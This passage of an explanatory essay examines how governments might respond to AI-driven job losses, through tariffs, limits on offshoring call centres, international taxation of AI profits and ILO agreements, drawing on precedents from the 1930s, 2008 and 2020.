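Governments can also try to protect jobs by restricting imports. The best-known example is the Smoot-Hawley tariff, which President Herbert Hoover signed in June 1930. Congress had begun work on it before the 1929 crash, mainly to help farmers, so unemployment does not fully explain it. The law raised already high US duties by roughly a sixth on average. Many duties were fixed sums per item, so they became heavier as prices fell. A $1 duty adds 25 per cent to the cost of a $4 import, but 40 per cent if the price drops to $2.50.

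Canada, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland were among the countries that retaliated. The economic historians Kris Mitchener, Kevin O'Rourke and Kirsten Wandschneider estimate that US exports to retaliating countries fell by around 30 per cent. The law was meant to protect American jobs, but American exporters lost work because of it.

In November 2008, G20 leaders promised to raise no new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months. The World Bank counted 47 new trade-restricting measures by 17 G20 members and other countries, so most of the G20 had broken the promise within about four months. But the damage was small, and the WTO estimated that new restrictions in the first year affected at most about 1 per cent of world imports.

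The pledge only partly explains this restraint. WTO members had already accepted legal ceilings on their tariffs, although many charged much less and could have raised tariffs lawfully. Governments also had other ways to fight unemployment, such as public spending and lower interest rates. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin found that such alternatives mattered in the 1930s, when countries that stayed on the gold standard, and so could not devalue or easily cut interest rates, raised more trade barriers than those that left it.

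G20 leaders renewed their 2008 pledge against protectionism for years but dropped it in 2018, after the United States turned against it. In 2025 the United States raised its average tariff to the highest level since the 1930s, without mass unemployment to prompt it. A new pledge after an AI labour shock would therefore start from a weaker position than the one in 2008.

Cutting interest rates and raising public spending might also do less to reverse job losses caused by AI. In an ordinary recession, these measures raise demand, and employers rehire. If AI can do the work more cheaply, some of the extra demand would go to AI services instead of workers. A government that had tried both measures without much success would be more tempted by protection.

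Services such as call centres do not pass through customs, so governments restrict them with tools other than import duties. A US bill with sponsors from both parties, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would make companies give notice before moving call centres abroad and bar those that do from some federal grants and loans. It would also let callers ask for a person in the United States and require companies to disclose when a caller is talking to AI. In June 2026, the Philippine and Indian industries were preparing to fight American restrictions, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026). The Straits Times points out that clients might put off expanding in the Philippines even before any rule takes effect. Filipino workers could therefore lose jobs because of American politics before AI replaces them.

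Disclosure might slow the use of chatbots in the United States a little, but the bill's main penalties fall on companies that send work abroad. Strict limits on AI would raise costs for American companies, whereas much of the harm from limits on offshoring falls on foreign workers, who cannot vote in US elections.

### Taxing AI's gains across borders

In principle, countries that gain from AI could compensate those that lose. In 2020, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of their profits if those passed a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output. That would now be well over $1 trillion a year, several times what any company has earned. A company might agree because it expects never to pay. But call-centre workers could lose their jobs long before any developer became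 that profitable, and governments could not easily enforce the promise unless it was a binding contract.

Governments have tried to share the right to tax large companies more widely. Under a plan that more than 130 countries supported in 2021, the countries where a multinational's customers are could tax a quarter of its profit above 10 per cent of revenue, if its revenue exceeded €20 billion. An AI developer with revenue of €30 billion and profit of €12 billion would have €9 billion of profit above that level, and countries would divide the right to tax €2.25 billion of it according to the developer's sales in each.

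This would do little for the Philippines. In the earlier example, an American bank buys the AI service from an American developer, so the sale happens in the United States and the Philippines collects no tax on it. A tax meant to compensate displaced workers would have to be divided among countries by where jobs were lost instead of where sales were made. Tax authorities would then need to agree on how many jobs each company's AI had removed in each country, which can't yet be established even with the best payroll studies.

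The plan has stalled in any case. Negotiators published a treaty text in October 2023, but it could hardly take effect without the United States, where so many of the affected companies are based. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force in the United States. The deal's other part, a 15 per cent minimum tax, has gone ahead through national laws, but in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules.

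UN members are negotiating a separate tax convention, due in 2027, and the talks cover taxing services sold across borders. The United States left them in February 2025. A country can tax digital companies without an international agreement, as France and Britain do, but Canada abandoned its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The threat of sanctions once forced tax havens to hand over bank records, but the United States, the country best able to make such threats, opposes taxing AI.

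### What speed and spread could change

The record favours national responses, usually with a soft international commitment alongside.

| Period | Main ILO result | What governments did themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | Conventions that few countries ratified | Tariffs, shorter working weeks and public works |
| 2008–2009 | Global Jobs Pact, non-binding | Stimulus and limited trade barriers |
| 2020–2021 | Call to action, non-binding | Benefits and furlough payments |
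| 2016–2026, no labour shock | Convention on platform work | National and EU rules on platforms |

A faster shock would not necessarily change this. Suppose AI removed 5 per cent of US jobs, about 8 million. US employers have recently laid off about 1.7 million people in a normal month. If every lost job meant one more layoff, the effect would depend heavily on how long the losses took:

| Time taken to lose 8 million jobs | Extra layoffs a month | Increase over a normal month |
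|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 67,000 | 4% |
| Two years | 333,000 | 20% |
| One year | 667,000 | 39% |

Spread over ten years, the losses would be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover. Over two years, they would resemble those of the recession after 2008, when the United States lost nearly 9 million jobs in about two years and the ILO adopted the non-binding Global Jobs Pact. Jobs disappeared even faster in 2020, which led to another non-binding text, but most of those jobs came back. Permanent losses at that speed have no close precedent and could make voters demand limits on AI itself.

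Even then, a government would not need a treaty for every kind of work. It could require hospitals to keep human receptionists without other countries' agreement, because foreign receptionists don't compete for those jobs. A similar rule for software companies or call centres would raise their costs relative to foreign rivals, as the forty-hour week did, so the government would have reason to want other countries to join. Demand for binding rules would therefore be strongest if AI quickly removed jobs in industries that compete internationally, in all the large economies at once. But in 1933 that kind of shared hardship helped to make the London conference fail, because leaders wanted to be free to act as they chose at home.

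If the losses fell mainly on countries that export services, their governments might struggle to repay foreign debts and have to borrow from the IMF. The loans would impose conditions on the borrowers, not on the AI companies that had taken the work. The Philippines would have little to bargain with. India might do better, since AI companies want access to its huge market and it could make that access depend on local jobs or taxes. The likely result would be a deal between India and a few companies, or between India and the United States, rather than a global convention.
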